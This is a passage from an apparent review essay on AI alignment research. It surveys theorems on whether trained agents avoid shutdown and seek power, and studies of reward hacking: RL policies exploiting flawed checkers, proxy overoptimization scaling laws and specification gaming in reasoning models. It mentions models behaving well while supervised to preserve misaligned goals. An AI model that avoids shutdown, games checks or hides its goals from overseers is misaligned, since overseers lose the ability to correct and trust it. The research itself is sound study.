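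Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that power-seeking extends from optimal policies to ε-optimal ones, whose return is at most ε below the maximum. But a nearly optimal agent can have several outcomes to choose from. Suppose shutdown is one of 100 final outcomes, each with an independent random reward between 0 and 1. Shutdown is the best outcome under 1 per cent of reward functions, but it is within 0.1 of the best under 11 per cent. An agent allowed to fall 0.1 short of the maximum could therefore choose shutdown eleven times as often as an optimal one.

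Turner and Tadepalli label their argument about real networks as speculation. They suggest that a highly capable trained agent may plan towards goals it represents internally, and that different training rewards may produce different internal goals. If both are true, changing the reward would retarget the agent, and training would produce power-seeking policies for most reward functions.

### Goals that fit the training data

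Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, replace part of this speculation with a model of training. They assume the agent learns a goal, which they represent as a reward function that may differ from the one used in training. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour during training is optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the agent's behaviour. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

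Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and where it can't reach any state it saw in training. Rearranging the rewards of these unseen states doesn't affect the agent's behaviour in training, so the rearranged goal is still compatible with that behaviour. The agent can collect the shutdown reward only once, but it can collect the rewards of some other states repeatedly, so shutdown is optimal only if its reward is higher than any of theirs. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward of one of these states then makes the agent carry on. If there are n such states, at least n out of every n + 1 compatible goals avoid shutdown, leaving ties aside.

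A state qualifies if the agent can visit it more than once in expectation, after discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, this includes every state that the agent can reach with certainty within 22 steps and then stay in. With a factor of 0.99, the limit is 459 steps. Nine qualifying states are enough for the agent to avoid shutdown under 90 per cent of compatible goals.

This answers the objection that designers don't choose rewards at random, because the argument concerns states where they never rewarded anything in training. But it still assumes an idealized agent, which no longer has to be optimal for the designer's reward in every situation but does have to be optimal for the goal it has learned.

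Krakovna and Kramar list several other assumptions, including that rewards are never negative. If every step of operation gave a small negative reward instead, shutting down would end those penalties and could be the better choice under many more goals. The assumption that matters most for real networks is that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set, which leaves out inductive bias.

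### The exchange between Ngo and Turner

Before the retargetability paper, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in an online exchange with Turner that thinking about optimal policies was misguided. He gave the example of human reproductive fitness, where the optimal policy is the best possible arrangement of neurons for leaving descendants. People with that arrangement would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, but Ngo argued that this hypothetical brain is irrelevant to predicting or changing what humans actually do.

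Turner replied that people often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to the optimal policy. He added that the proofs he knew of covered tabular algorithms, which keep a separate entry for every state, and that nobody uses these for serious applications. Ngo answered that almost none of the non-trivial convergence results hold when a network estimates values instead of looking them up. Even for tabular learners, the usual guarantees require visiting every state many times. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token texts, and a training run could visit only a tiny fraction of them.

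Turner also argued that anyone who thinks a proposal is unsafe at the optimum but safe on realistic training paths needs a strong account of why. The rare-exploit example showed that this demand is fair if designers plan to keep increasing optimization pressure. It is less reasonable if the optimum stays out of reach however much pressure they add. Ngo thought the optimum would normally be out of reach, because an optimal policy for anything like the real world would require infinite computation.

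Turner compared his theorems to a physicist's spherical cow, a simple model that can be refined by adding the details that turn out to matter. Ngo objected that some simple models describe a different phenomenon. In his view, an optimal tabular policy is a cheat sheet, and it looks like skill only in very simple cases. He added that he knew almost nothing about the optimal policy for StarCraft but could still make useful claims about AlphaStar, a system trained to play it. Norton makes a similar point about limits with his example of ellipsoids.

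Later in the exchange, Turner gave an argument that doesn't depend on the agent being optimal. He couldn't predict how Garry Kasparov would open a game of chess, but he could predict that Kasparov wouldn't let him win in two moves. Similarly, if humans can see that most goals are easier to achieve by avoiding shutdown, a much more intelligent agent can see it too. This argument is more convincing than the appeal to convergence because it requires only that the agent notice an obvious improvement.

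However, it also requires that the agent choose its actions by their consequences for some goal. Ngo questioned this as well, suggesting that neural networks might be good at learning to follow rules and bad at learning to plan towards distant outcomes. Training on almost any reward could then produce agents that perform well without ever seeking power. This disagreement is about what kind of agent training produces, and it would remain even if everyone stopped using optimal policies as a model.

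Turner later wrote, in a note added to his side of the exchange, that Ngo had been right about optimal policies and that his own mistake in disagreeing had made his work much less impactful. He still thought the theorems were informative about an agent's internal utility function, as opposed to optimal policies for a reward function. He also considers the retargetability paper more applicable to realistic agents than the original paper.

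His change of mind fits his essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. As Turner and Tadepalli summarize it, reward changes a network's parameters during training, but this doesn't ensure that the network will pursue reward in unfamiliar situations. So knowing that a policy would earn a lot of reward is not enough to predict that training will produce it.

Turner illustrates this gap with wolves and sniper rifles. A wolf that could use a sniper rifle would presumably catch more prey and leave more offspring, but no path of small, heritable improvements leads from ordinary wolves to ones that can shoot. Similarly, DQN never reaches the treasure in the other rooms, even though it is worth points. The wolf example shows that an advantage can be unreachable, but it doesn't show that avoiding shutdown is one such advantage. Avoiding shutdown may take only a small change in behaviour, which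 an agent that often works on long tasks could come across by accident.

Someone can reject optimal policies as a model of trained ones and still predict that trained policies will seek power. Ngo is an author of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which argues that highly capable policies with broad, misaligned goals would tend to seek power. According to the paper, such policies would behave well while they expected supervisors to penalize misbehaviour, and the high reward they earned would reinforce their misaligned goals. This argument doesn't require an optimal policy, but it does require training to produce a policy that has broad goals and can reason about its supervisors.

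### Thorstad's objections

Whereas Ngo thought that the theorems' agents were unrealistically good at optimizing, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that their minds are unrealistically simple. He calls this the "wise fool problem". The argument for catastrophe needs agents clever enough to overpower humanity, but it models them with simple forms of reinforcement learning that don't even capture human thought. He also distinguishes what training rewards from what a network may learn to optimize internally. Turner and Tadepalli's prediction about trained agents depends on a link between the two, and Thorstad is right that their formal results don't establish one.

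In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad tests the counting argument with a thought experiment that replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. If agents really would go, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If agents would instead treat all these states as much the same, the number of states is not a good guide to their behaviour.

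The second answer seems right, and it shows a weakness in the count. The count depends on how the modeller divides the world into states, whereas a trained agent's choices depend on which differences matter to its goals. Permuting those goals might still give a meaningful count, but someone would first have to find out what they are.

Instrumental convergence may also predict little about agents that do pursue goals effectively. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea but argues that in many situations no relevant notion of power ranks the agent's options, so the theory can't predict which one the agent will take. It is more likely to be predictive when an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

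Thorstad's most relevant objection to the idealization is that rearranged values are "motivationally inert". An agent that values shutdown most will shut down, even if most rearrangements of its values would make it stay on. Those rearrangements matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them, and the original model can't show this because it includes no learning or training environment. Thorstad compares the agent to a person deciding whether to help an old lady across the street. Adding robbery, blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of rearranged values that favour a crime, but it barely increases the chance that this person commits one.

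Thorstad expects a superintelligent agent with reasonable training to learn that disempowering humanity is worse than shutting down. He reports telling GPT-4o to cure cancer as quickly as possible and asking whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. The model refused and gave moral reasons, which he offers as evidence that language models don't pursue badly specified goals literally. This shows that the model can recognize the problem when someone describes it, but it's weak evidence about how an agent would act over a long task. Thorstad also sets aside whether artificial agents optimize goals at all, so he doesn't challenge that part of the idealization.

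Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is a partial answer to the charge of inertness, because it models training. However, it assumes that an agent's behaviour in training is no evidence of how it values unseen states, whereas Thorstad expects good training to carry over. The CoinRun agent fits neither assumption, because its goal carried over consistently to new levels but was the wrong goal.

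## Do inductive bias and limited search keep networks from exploiting proxies?

Defenders of the bounded-learner view expect many exploits to be far out of reach for trained networks. They argue that training samples too few outputs to find these exploits and tends to produce solutions close to what the model already does. Researchers can test both claims on language models by comparing samples from the base and trained policies.

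### Why training can't reward what it never samples

Reinforcement learning for language models usually relies on a policy gradient. For a prompt x, the model samples a group of G outputs y₁, …, y_G, and the training program scores them and updates the parameters θ by

θ ← θ + η · (1/G) Σ Aᵢ · ∇ log π_θ(yᵢ | x).

Here η is the step size, and ∇ log π_θ(yᵢ | x) is the direction of parameter change that makes output yᵢ more likely. The advantage Aᵢ is positive if the output scored better than its group's average and negative if it scored worse. The sum covers only sampled outputs, so the update doesn't directly reinforce an exploit that the model never produces, however high its proxy reward would have been.

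Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that whole prompts can also drop out of training. They consider group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method that sets the advantage to (rᵢ − r̄)/σ, where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the outputs all fail or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. In a group of eight, a lone success has an advantage of 2.65, while each of seven successes has an advantage of only 0.38. An exploit that scores 1 is therefore reinforced most strongly on hard problems, where honest attempts fail, and not at all when the rest of the group also scores 1.

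Limited search protects well against exploits that work on a single problem but poorly against general ones, which training has many more chances to sample. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 7,500 maths problems for 140 steps, with 1,024 problems per step and eight samples per problem. The run produced about 1.15 million samples, but only about 150 for each problem. Suppose an exploit has a probability of one in 10,000 per sample. If it works on only one problem, such a run has about a 1.5 per cent chance of sampling it. If it works on every problem, perhaps because it fools the answer checker, the run would sample it about 115 times on average.

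### Can training go beyond the base policy's reach?

Since 2025, researchers have debated whether reinforcement learning can teach a language model to solve problems that its base model couldn't. Most of the evidence concerns correct answers to maths problems. But the policy gradient treats an exploit like any other output with the same reward, so the debate is also relevant to which exploits training can find.

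The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled outputs is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its expected pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A problem with p = 0.01 looks almost unsolvable at k = 1, but the model has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained on verifiable rewards, which a program assigns by checking the final answer. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative reasoning problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. In another experiment,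 training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent but lowered pass@256. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. *Distillation*, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, did expand the range of problems a base model could solve.

A smaller check supports the same conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school maths problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples.

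The main reply came from ProRL, which trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer than usual and took several measures to keep it exploring. Its developers argued that training fails to expand the range of problems a model can solve only where the base model is already well trained. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested the released ProRL models on 3,404 questions, with up to 16,384 attempts per question. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model did solve. Much of its improvement came from more often solving problems that the base model solved only rarely. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, it succeeded 96 per cent of the time with one attempt, compared with 12 per cent for the base model, but both reached 100 per cent with 2,048 attempts.

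Chen and colleagues argue that such losses can hide real gains. If a model solves a problem once in eight samples, its estimated pass@256 is almost 100 per cent. Further training on that problem can't add to what the model can solve, but it still concentrates probability on the model's most likely solutions. In their experiment, training from epoch 5 to epoch 20 raised average pass@1 on two hard tests only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but the model lost more problems than it gained.

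They also trained a model only on problems where all eight samples had failed, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on hard tests, even though it had no successes to learn from. Unlike GRPO, their method gives each failure a reward of −1 without subtracting the group's average, so training moves probability from failures to other outputs. An unsampled exploit can gain probability in the same way, though probably not much. Suppose failures hold 90 per cent of the probability, and training moves all of it to the other outputs in proportion to their current probabilities. An exploit with a probability of one in a billion would rise only to one in a hundred million.

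Newer comparisons of released models find that training lets them solve few problems that their base models could not. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 trained models with their base models, which already wrote out long chains of reasoning. Problems that one model solved and the other failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points to the trained model's score, after subtracting those that only the base model solved. Yang resampled or read the answers to the 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and confirmed just 3.5 per cent of them. In a separate small training run, reward raised a problem's solve rate only after the model had sampled a success on it, as the policy gradient would suggest.

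Reinforcement learning may expand a model's abilities more on tasks with several steps. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a search agent on questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, such as the nationality of a film's director. Out of 100 test questions, the trained agent solved five that the base agent had missed in 64 attempts, and missed one that the base agent had solved. If the two agents were equally good, a split at least that uneven among six questions would still happen about 22 per cent of the time. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent did better with two attempts than its base model with sixteen, but sixteen attempts are too few to show that the base model could not solve a question.

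Even a thousand failed attempts wouldn't show that a model cannot solve a problem, since no text has a probability of exactly zero under a standard language model. If a model fails 1,024 independent attempts, its success probability could still be as high as 0.3 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a run that samples each problem 150 times would have a 36 per cent chance of solving a given problem at least once. Some of the problems that seem newly solvable after training may therefore have already been solvable by ordinary search.

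### Building up to distant solutions

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that training can go well beyond the base policy. A small network was pretrained on single steps in an artificial language, where fixed rules expand or shorten strings. It was then rewarded for reducing a string to the correct symbol within 256 tokens. The ordinary step-by-step solutions to hard problems exceeded this limit, so solving them required shortcuts that merged several steps into one.

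With 1,024 attempts at each problem, the pretrained network solved 14 of 80 test problems and none of the 32 hardest. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. Most of the training problems were easy enough to solve without shortcuts. The network first got better at single steps. After about 5,000 training iterations, it began to merge steps into shortcuts, and by about iteration 12,500 it used these more often than single steps. It then reused the shortcuts on new problems. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model that they trained to simplify logical circuits.

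A learner could presumably build up a complicated exploit in the same way if each of its simpler component tricks earns some reward. The initial probability of the full exploit would then greatly understate the risk. A longer training run might reach an exploit that a shorter one would miss.

The experiment's reward depended only on the format and the final symbol, so a solution could break the rules along the way and still score 1. Reinforcement learning with GRPO kept these solutions rare. Rejection fine-tuning, which trains the network to imitate all of its outputs that scored 1, made them much more common.

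The explanation is that GRPO also learns from failures. It changes the frequency of a feature in the outputs roughly in proportion to

k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n),

the share of the group's n successes that contain the feature minus the share of its failures that do. Suppose an invalid step appears in two of four successes and three of four failures. GRPO makes it less common because 0.5 − 0.75 is negative, while rejection fine-tuning copies it from the two successes. However, a trick that always earns the reward never appears in a failure, so GRPO never pushes it down. The method weeds out unreliable shortcuts and reinforces reliable exploits.

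### Does training prefer small changes?

Exploits may also stay rare because training settles on a solution near the base policy. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find one with a small KL divergence from the base policy. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on maths, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which imitates fixed example answers. At similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the models' old abilities, even without a KL penalty.

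To find the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the science questions. Two learned from the model's own outputs and two from outside examples, and one of each pair also learned from wrong answers. The methods that used the model's own outputs changed the model less, as measured by KL divergence, whether or not they learned from wrong answers. Sampling from the current policy therefore seems to keep the changes small.

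They also prove a theorem for rewards of 0 or 1. Under certain conditions, including that any mixture of two available policies is also available, the policy gradient converges to the full-reward policy π with the smallest KL(π ‖ π₀). If every policy is available, this is the base policy with all failing outputs removed:

π(y) = π₀(y) / P₀(reward = 1), for every output y that scores 1.

The nearest full-reward policy keeps rewarded outputs in the same proportions as the base policy, so how often it exploits the checker depends on how common honest solutions are. Suppose the base policy solves a problem honestly 20 per cent of the time and exploits the checker 0.1 per cent of the time. The nearest full-reward policy then exploits the checker only 0.5 per cent of the time. If the problem is harder, so that the base policy solves it honestly only 0.001 per cent of the time but exploits the checker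 as often as before, the nearest full-reward policy exploits the checker 99 per cent of the time.

A preference for small changes therefore favours whichever is closer, an honest solution or an exploit.

Ordinary gradient ascent doesn't keep these proportions exactly. Suppose a policy has a separate adjustable score for each output and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, as a language model does for each token. The logarithm of the ratio between two rewarded outputs a and b then changes at the rate

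(π(a) − π(b)) · (1 − J),

where J is the expected proxy reward. The more common output pulls ahead. If we treat all failures as one output in the example with 20 per cent honest solutions, the exploit's probability falls to about one in 4,000 by the time the policy earns 99 per cent of the reward. In the harder example, the exploit starts ahead and its lead grows. This fits the loss of rare solutions that Yue and colleagues observed.

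An experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues also suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't reach exactly the nearest policy. They trained a small network to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, a task simple enough that they could calculate the nearest perfect policy. Supervised training towards that policy preserved more of the network's old abilities than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning also changes the policy only a little compared with supervised fine-tuning, but much more than best-of-n does for the same proxy gain.

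The theorem gives no protection against an exploit that scores higher than every honest solution. If an exploit earns 1 and the best honest solution earns 0.9, every policy with the highest expected reward always exploits, including the one nearest to the base policy. This can easily happen with a learned reward model, because it gives many different scores instead of just 0 and 1. Training that starts near honest solutions may take a long time to find the exploit, but unlimited optimization would still end at the exploit despite the preference for small changes.

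### Following the slope of a flawed proxy

Sampling methods find an exploit only if they happen to draw one, but a method that follows the proxy's gradient can move directly towards one. Garrabrant asked how gradient descent interacts with Goodhart's law, and two participants in a workshop with him wrote a small simulation to study the question.

Their true reward was a neural network that took ten numbers between 0 and 1 as input. They trained it on random data to make it less smooth and harder to copy. The proxy was a second network of the same shape that learned the true reward from only 50 points. They drew a million random inputs and moved each one for 50 steps in the direction that raised the proxy reward. They compared these optimized inputs with random inputs that had almost the same proxy reward. The optimized inputs had lower true rewards, averaged over ten repetitions.

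The simulation showed no such difference for best-of-100, because that method only picks the random input with the highest proxy reward. Gradient steps move to new inputs by following the slopes of both the true reward and the proxy's error, so a larger share of the same proxy reward can come from error.

The result reversed when the researchers trained the proxy to match the slopes of the true reward at the sampled points instead of its values. Gradient steps then found inputs with higher true rewards than random inputs with the same proxy reward. A designer who plans to use gradients may therefore do better with a proxy that accurately predicts which changes increase the true reward, even if it predicts the reward itself less accurately.

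This was an informal experiment with tiny networks, and another researcher who tried something similar with random polynomials got no clear result. It also doesn't represent how language models are usually trained. A policy gradient follows the slope of the log-probability of sampled outputs and uses only their scores, so it doesn't need the slope of the reward. The experiment is more relevant to methods that directly adjust an image or another input to raise a reward model's score. For these methods, it is some evidence that gradient search exploits a proxy more than random search does at the same proxy reward.

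### When the base policy already knows the exploit

Pretraining can make exploits much easier to find. Human writing describes many ways to game tests, such as memorizing an answer key or writing code that recognizes a test's inputs and returns the expected results. A network that starts from random parameters would have to find such a trick by chance, but a pretrained language model may produce it with no further training.

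Pretraining can remove most of the protection that comes from limited search by making exploits more likely. Suppose a general exploit has a probability of one in ten million per sample. A run of 1.15 million samples would have only an 11 per cent chance of finding it. If pretraining has made the exploit a thousand times more likely, the run would sample it about 115 times. The multiplier is invented, and the real one will differ between exploits. But even an increase this large could be hard to notice before the run, because the exploit would still appear in only one output in 10,000.

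Abdulsalam and colleagues provide indirect evidence that pretraining matters in this way. They varied how often strings were shortened rather than expanded in the pretraining data. Whether reinforcement learning later developed the merged steps depended on whether pretraining had taught the network to combine single steps into longer reductions. They studied useful strategies, but an exploit that builds on familiar steps should depend on pretraining in the same way.

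A few examples can change which solutions training finds. Cai and colleagues picked 20 problems near or beyond the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, trained the model on a stronger model's solutions to them, and then used reinforcement learning. After three rounds of this, average pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. A few written descriptions of exploits might have a similar effect. But they would probably have less influence if they were scattered through a huge pretraining corpus than if they were taught immediately before reinforcement learning, as Cai and colleagues' solutions were.

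Base models already reach some correct answers by flawed reasoning, which earns full reward because the checker grades only the answer. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest school maths problems that each model had answered correctly. They found no correct chain of reasoning for one of the base model's 25 problems and two of the trained model's 25. These numbers are too small to show that training made flawed reasoning more common, but they do show that training didn't eliminate it.

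Pretraining can also lower the risk. If it makes honest solutions more likely, an exploit with the same reward makes up a smaller share of the trained policy's outputs. The exploit's share depends on how much pretraining raises its probability relative to that of honest solutions. A model that can cheat on easy tests in many ways may still rarely do so after training, because it can also pass them honestly.

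### Which protections depend on present methods?

How much limited search protects against exploits depends partly on how many samples training draws. No policy-gradient method directly reinforces an exploit that training never samples, but designers who draw more samples will find rarer exploits. Designers also have good reasons to extend the range of problems a model can solve. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the debate over whether training does this unresolved, but suggests that it may unlock new behaviour near the edge of what the base model can do. Both Cai and Chen therefore direct more training towards problems that the model seldom or never solves. An exploit has the fewest honest solutions to compete with on those problems, so a method that helps a model learn harder maths may also help it find exploits.

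The preference for small changes should last as long as designers start from a pretrained model and train it on its own outputs. It makes an exploit less likely when honest solutions are more common and earn at least as much reward, but more likely when honest solutions are rarer. GRPO's tendency to suppress unreliable shortcuts is more specific to the method, since rejection fine-tuning lacks it, and neither method removes an exploit that always works. Designers could also filter descriptions of test-gaming out of the pretraining data, although a model might still work out some of the same tricks from its general knowledge of programming.

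A designer can sample the base policy on a task before training, collect the outputs with high proxy reward, and count how many are exploits. This works well for easy tasks, where such outputs are plentiful. Hard tasks may yield too few for a useful count, and exploits are most likely to outnumber genuine solutions on these tasks.

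## Do stronger networks exploit proxies more?

Stronger networks should find both exploits and honest solutions more easily. Which effect is larger may depend on whether the strength comes from optimizing one model harder, training a larger model with the same method, or moving to a newer generation of models. On the limit view, all three should increase exploitation. Comparing generations is the weakest test of this prediction, because developers change the data, the training methods and the safety measures at the same time.

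### Small networks trained from scratch

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained networks of different sizes on the proxies, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, and also measured the true reward.

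For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of these cases, it fell suddenly once the networks passed a certain size. In one example, a network controls a car joining a motorway from a slip road. The designer wants short journey times, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Small networks let the car join, which slows the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stop it on the slip road. The average speed rises because the cars already on the motorway, which are far more numerous, no longer have to slow down. But the stopped car is stuck, so the average journey takes longer.

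Because the behaviour changes suddenly, tests on smaller networks give little warning. Pan and colleagues tried to detect harmful policies by comparing their action probabilities with those of a smaller, trusted network. Every detector did little better than chance, or worse, in at least one of the five settings they tested.

The sudden falls fit the limit view, but the other four proxies did no harm as the networks grew. One of them rewarded the plane in Riverraid for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's ordinary score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints, so the added skill raised both rewards. The researchers wrote the proxies themselves, so five failures out of nine is not an estimate of how often a real proxy would fail.

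The five failures may also not all be exploits. In the diabetes simulation, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost to a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk by giving more insulin, which cost more than it saved in emergency visits. At the paper's prices of $1,350 per visit and $0.32 per unit of insulin, one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 units. A designer who cared mainly about health would consider the larger networks' policy an improvement.

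Pan and colleagues also varied training time and the precision of the agent's control. With a second Riverraid proxy, which gave too little weight to smooth movement, true reward did not fall as the networks grew, but it rose and then fell when one network trained for longer. Network size and training time are therefore not interchangeable measures of optimization pressure. In the traffic simulation, an agent with finer control over the car's acceleration reached a different policy, which earned about the same proxy reward but a lower true reward. This isn't a Goodhart drop, because the proxy reward didn't rise.

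In most of the settings, proxy and true reward had a clear positive correlation, even under the trained policies that did harm. A designer who relied on that correlation would have trusted several of the bad proxies.

### Optimizing one language model harder

Gao and colleagues measured how true reward changes as the optimization pressure on a language model increases. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels to serve as proxies.

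Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and let R be the gain in gold reward over the base policy. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · log d).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Loosely, α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. With both methods, the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising, which is a Goodhart drop. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-n from results with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then successfully predicted the results with up to 60,000.

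The gold reward would have kept rising if rewards and errors were independent and followed bell curves, so its fall rules out that mild case. Gao and colleagues think the proxy fails mainly on answers unlike those it was trained on. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

If the formulas hold far enough past the peak, best-of-n loses its entire gain at four times the peak's KL divergence, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times. If best-of-n peaks at 1,000 candidates, losing the whole gain would take about 50 billion. Under reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so about 2.7 times as many steps as at the peak would be enough. The computation required therefore keeps best-of-n from losing its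 whole gain in practice, but gives reinforcement learning little protection.

A KL penalty made training settle earlier, like early stopping, but it didn't increase the policy's gold reward at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

More preference data makes the proxy better, so designers can optimize it further. Below about 2,000 comparisons, Gao's reward models were hardly better than chance. Above that, more data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization. Khalaf and colleagues found that Goodhart drops in true reward under best-of-n were easier to see when the proxy had learned from less data or from noisy labels. In some of their runs, though, the true reward fell from the start.

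Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, work out how much further the data allows a designer to go. In their model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. A designer has M comparisons and a KL budget of K, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. The gain in expected gold reward is then at most

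σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise the limit, because the comparisons contain no more information to exploit. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify about 2.3 more nats of divergence, which under best-of-n means roughly ten times as many candidates.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and searched up to 8,192 candidates. As they increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, the peak gain grew slowly, in line with √(log M), which rises by only 40 per cent over this range. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost equally well, but M and √M fitted much worse for every proxy.

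The theory explains why the gold reward levels off with more optimization, but not why it falls. The proxy in the proof is the expected gold reward of an answer given all the comparisons, so it is right on average even for the answers it rates highest. Optimizing it further therefore can't reduce the expected gold reward. But a trained reward model can give a high score to an unusual answer for which it has little evidence, so strong optimization can lower the gold reward.

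In all of these experiments, the "true" reward was the output of another model, called the gold model. The experiments measure how far a proxy trained to copy the gold model departs from it under optimization. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, they don't measure any gap between the gold model and what people want. Very strong optimization may also reach answers that the gold model itself misjudges. If it overrates them, further optimization starts to make answers worse earlier than the curve shows.

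Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested whether reinforcement learning on maths and programming problems makes models more likely to exploit flaws in other tasks. They built eight settings with flaws that a model could exploit. In one, a model has to complete a list of assignments, but the file describing one assignment is empty. The automatic check tests only the format of the answers, so a model can pass by making up an answer to that assignment.

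The researchers compared four models that had undergone such training with their earlier versions. In every pair, the trained model exploited the settings more often, by 32 to 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in programming settings and 43 per cent in the others. This supports the limit view when one model is trained further. Part of the increase may reflect ability alone, because some earlier models got stuck before they could reach the exploit.

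Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested six models at two levels of reasoning effort. All six exploited proxies more at the higher level, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Two Claude models exploited proxies at least as often without reasoning as with it.

### Larger policies and larger reward models

A larger policy might exploit a proxy more effectively, but a larger reward model is usually a better proxy. In Gao's experiments, gold reward was higher and declined more slowly when the reward model was larger. If developers enlarge both together, the better proxy could outweigh any increase in exploitation.

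To isolate the effect of policy size, Gao and colleagues optimized language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, but it didn't overoptimize more. Both policies reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. After the same number of training steps, the larger policy had moved less, as measured by KL divergence. They repeated the comparison with a much larger reward model and got similar results.

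This result fits the bounded-learner view, because a stronger policy came no closer to the proxy's optimum. But it compares only two network sizes, one five times the other. Pan and colleagues might also have missed the sudden falls they found if they had compared only two networks so close in size.

The kind of network probably matters too. Pan's smallest networks may have been unable to represent the harmful policy, in which case extra parameters made new behaviour possible. Gao's smaller policy could already write any answer, including those the proxy overrated. Enlarging a policy may therefore matter most when the exploit requires a skill the smaller policy lacks.

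Some algorithms train the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model, so a larger network improves both the learner and its implicit proxy. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), these algorithms follow the same curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length, so here a larger network was less prone to this one crude exploit.

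Two experiments from 2026 suggest opposite answers. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models that work with more than one kind of input, such as text and images, hacked their rewards less as they grew, up to 32 billion parameters. But even at the largest size, a reward based only on outcomes still did harm on average, whereas one that took account of the answer helped at every size. Even the best combination left a hacking rate of 11.9 per cent.

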